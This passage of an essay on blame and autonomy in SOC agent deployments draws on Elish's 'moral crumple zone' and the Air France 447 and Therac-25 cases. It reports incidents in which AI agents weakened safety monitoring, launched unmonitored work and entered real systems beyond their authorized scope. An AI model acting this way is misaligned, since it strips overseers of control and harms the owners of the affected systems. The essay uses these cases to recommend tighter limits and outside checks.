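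One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. Investigators found problems with the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the pilots' response, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

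Elish argues that aviation rules encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though computers now do much of the flying. She writes, "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if the pilot cannot realistically use that time.

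Suppose a SOC analyst with two minutes for each request approves an agent's request to isolate a workstation that turns out to be running the payroll. The agent selected the evidence, its vendor designed the approval screen, and the SOC manager decided how many requests one person would handle. Yet the incident report might call this analyst error, and the vendor could defend itself by pointing out that its agent asked for approval.

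When an agent isolates a workstation on its own, the on-call lead who gets the page can be blamed for an action they could not have prevented. If the lead receives the page at 3:03 and opens it at 3:40, the log shows a 37-minute delay, and an investigator might conclude that the lead failed to supervise the agent. The lead may not even have had permission to release the workstation.

Not every automated system shifts blame this way. Elish contrasts the crash with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident. Her article is about public perceptions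 of blame, mostly in the United States, and doesn't analyze legal liability.

The analyst is sometimes to blame, for example for approving all ten requests in a quiet shift without opening the evidence. To distinguish this analyst from an overloaded one, a SOC needs to record what the approval screen showed, how many other requests were waiting, and what the approver had permission to do.

### Authority moves to the person who sets the policy

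When an agent isolates a computer unattended, a person has still authorized the action, but in advance and without knowing which computer it would affect. A label such as "AI acts alone" describes what the agent does and leaves out the manager who allowed it to take five workstations offline.

Moving a decision from the analyst on duty to the SOC manager can improve it, because the manager can set the limits in advance, ask the accounts department when its computers must stay online, and test the rule before using it. An analyst with two minutes to decide at 3 a.m. has no time for this. Because the manager's name is on the policy, an investigator can also question the manager as well as the analyst.

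However, moving from case-by-case approval to written limits can take authority away from the accounts department, which owns the workstation. When an analyst approved each isolation, they could phone the department first and learn that payroll was running. Under the written limits, the department has a say only if the manager consulted it beforehand. The change in autonomy level is the same whether or not anyone consulted the department.

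### When an agent misreads its permission

The level records what people have allowed, but an agent acts on its own interpretation of its instructions. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from October about two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

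In September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had entered real outside systems during tests described to them as simulations. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

OpenAI's agents were doing internal engineering work, and Anthropic's models were taking part in cybersecurity tests. Because neither was a SOC deployment, the cases don't show how often a SOC agent would exceed its authority, but they show that an agent can interpret its authority differently than its operators intended.

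Incomplete limits make unauthorized actions more likely. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents had permission to attack only certain simulated networks. The instructions listed those networks and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use their open internet access. One model took two unauthorized actions, and the institute said this omission may have contributed.

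The limits a SOC sets for an agent can have similar gaps. "Isolate employee workstations only" doesn't specify whether the agent may change the asset inventory, log in to another system to find a workstation's owner, or turn off an alert that keeps repeating. The SOC can reduce the risk by forbidding anything the limits don't mention and giving the agent's account only the permissions it needs.

Even a clear limit can conflict with a later instruction. Suppose a shift lead tells the agent not to page anyone about the night's maintenance. If the agent interprets this too broadly, it might isolate the accounts workstation and page nobody. The isolation would move from step 7 to step 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because people would learn of it only if they looked. The SOC's records would still show Write L3, and nobody would have approved that move. To prevent this, the endpoint product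 should send the page, and the agent's account should have no access to the notification settings.

OpenAI's response also relied on a check outside the agent. It already required an automated reviewer for internal use of its coding agents and expected that reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures. According to Zorz, OpenAI has now specifically instructed the reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also found cases in which a monitored agent launched unmonitored work. A SOC should therefore check that its limits and logging also cover any agent that its own agent starts.
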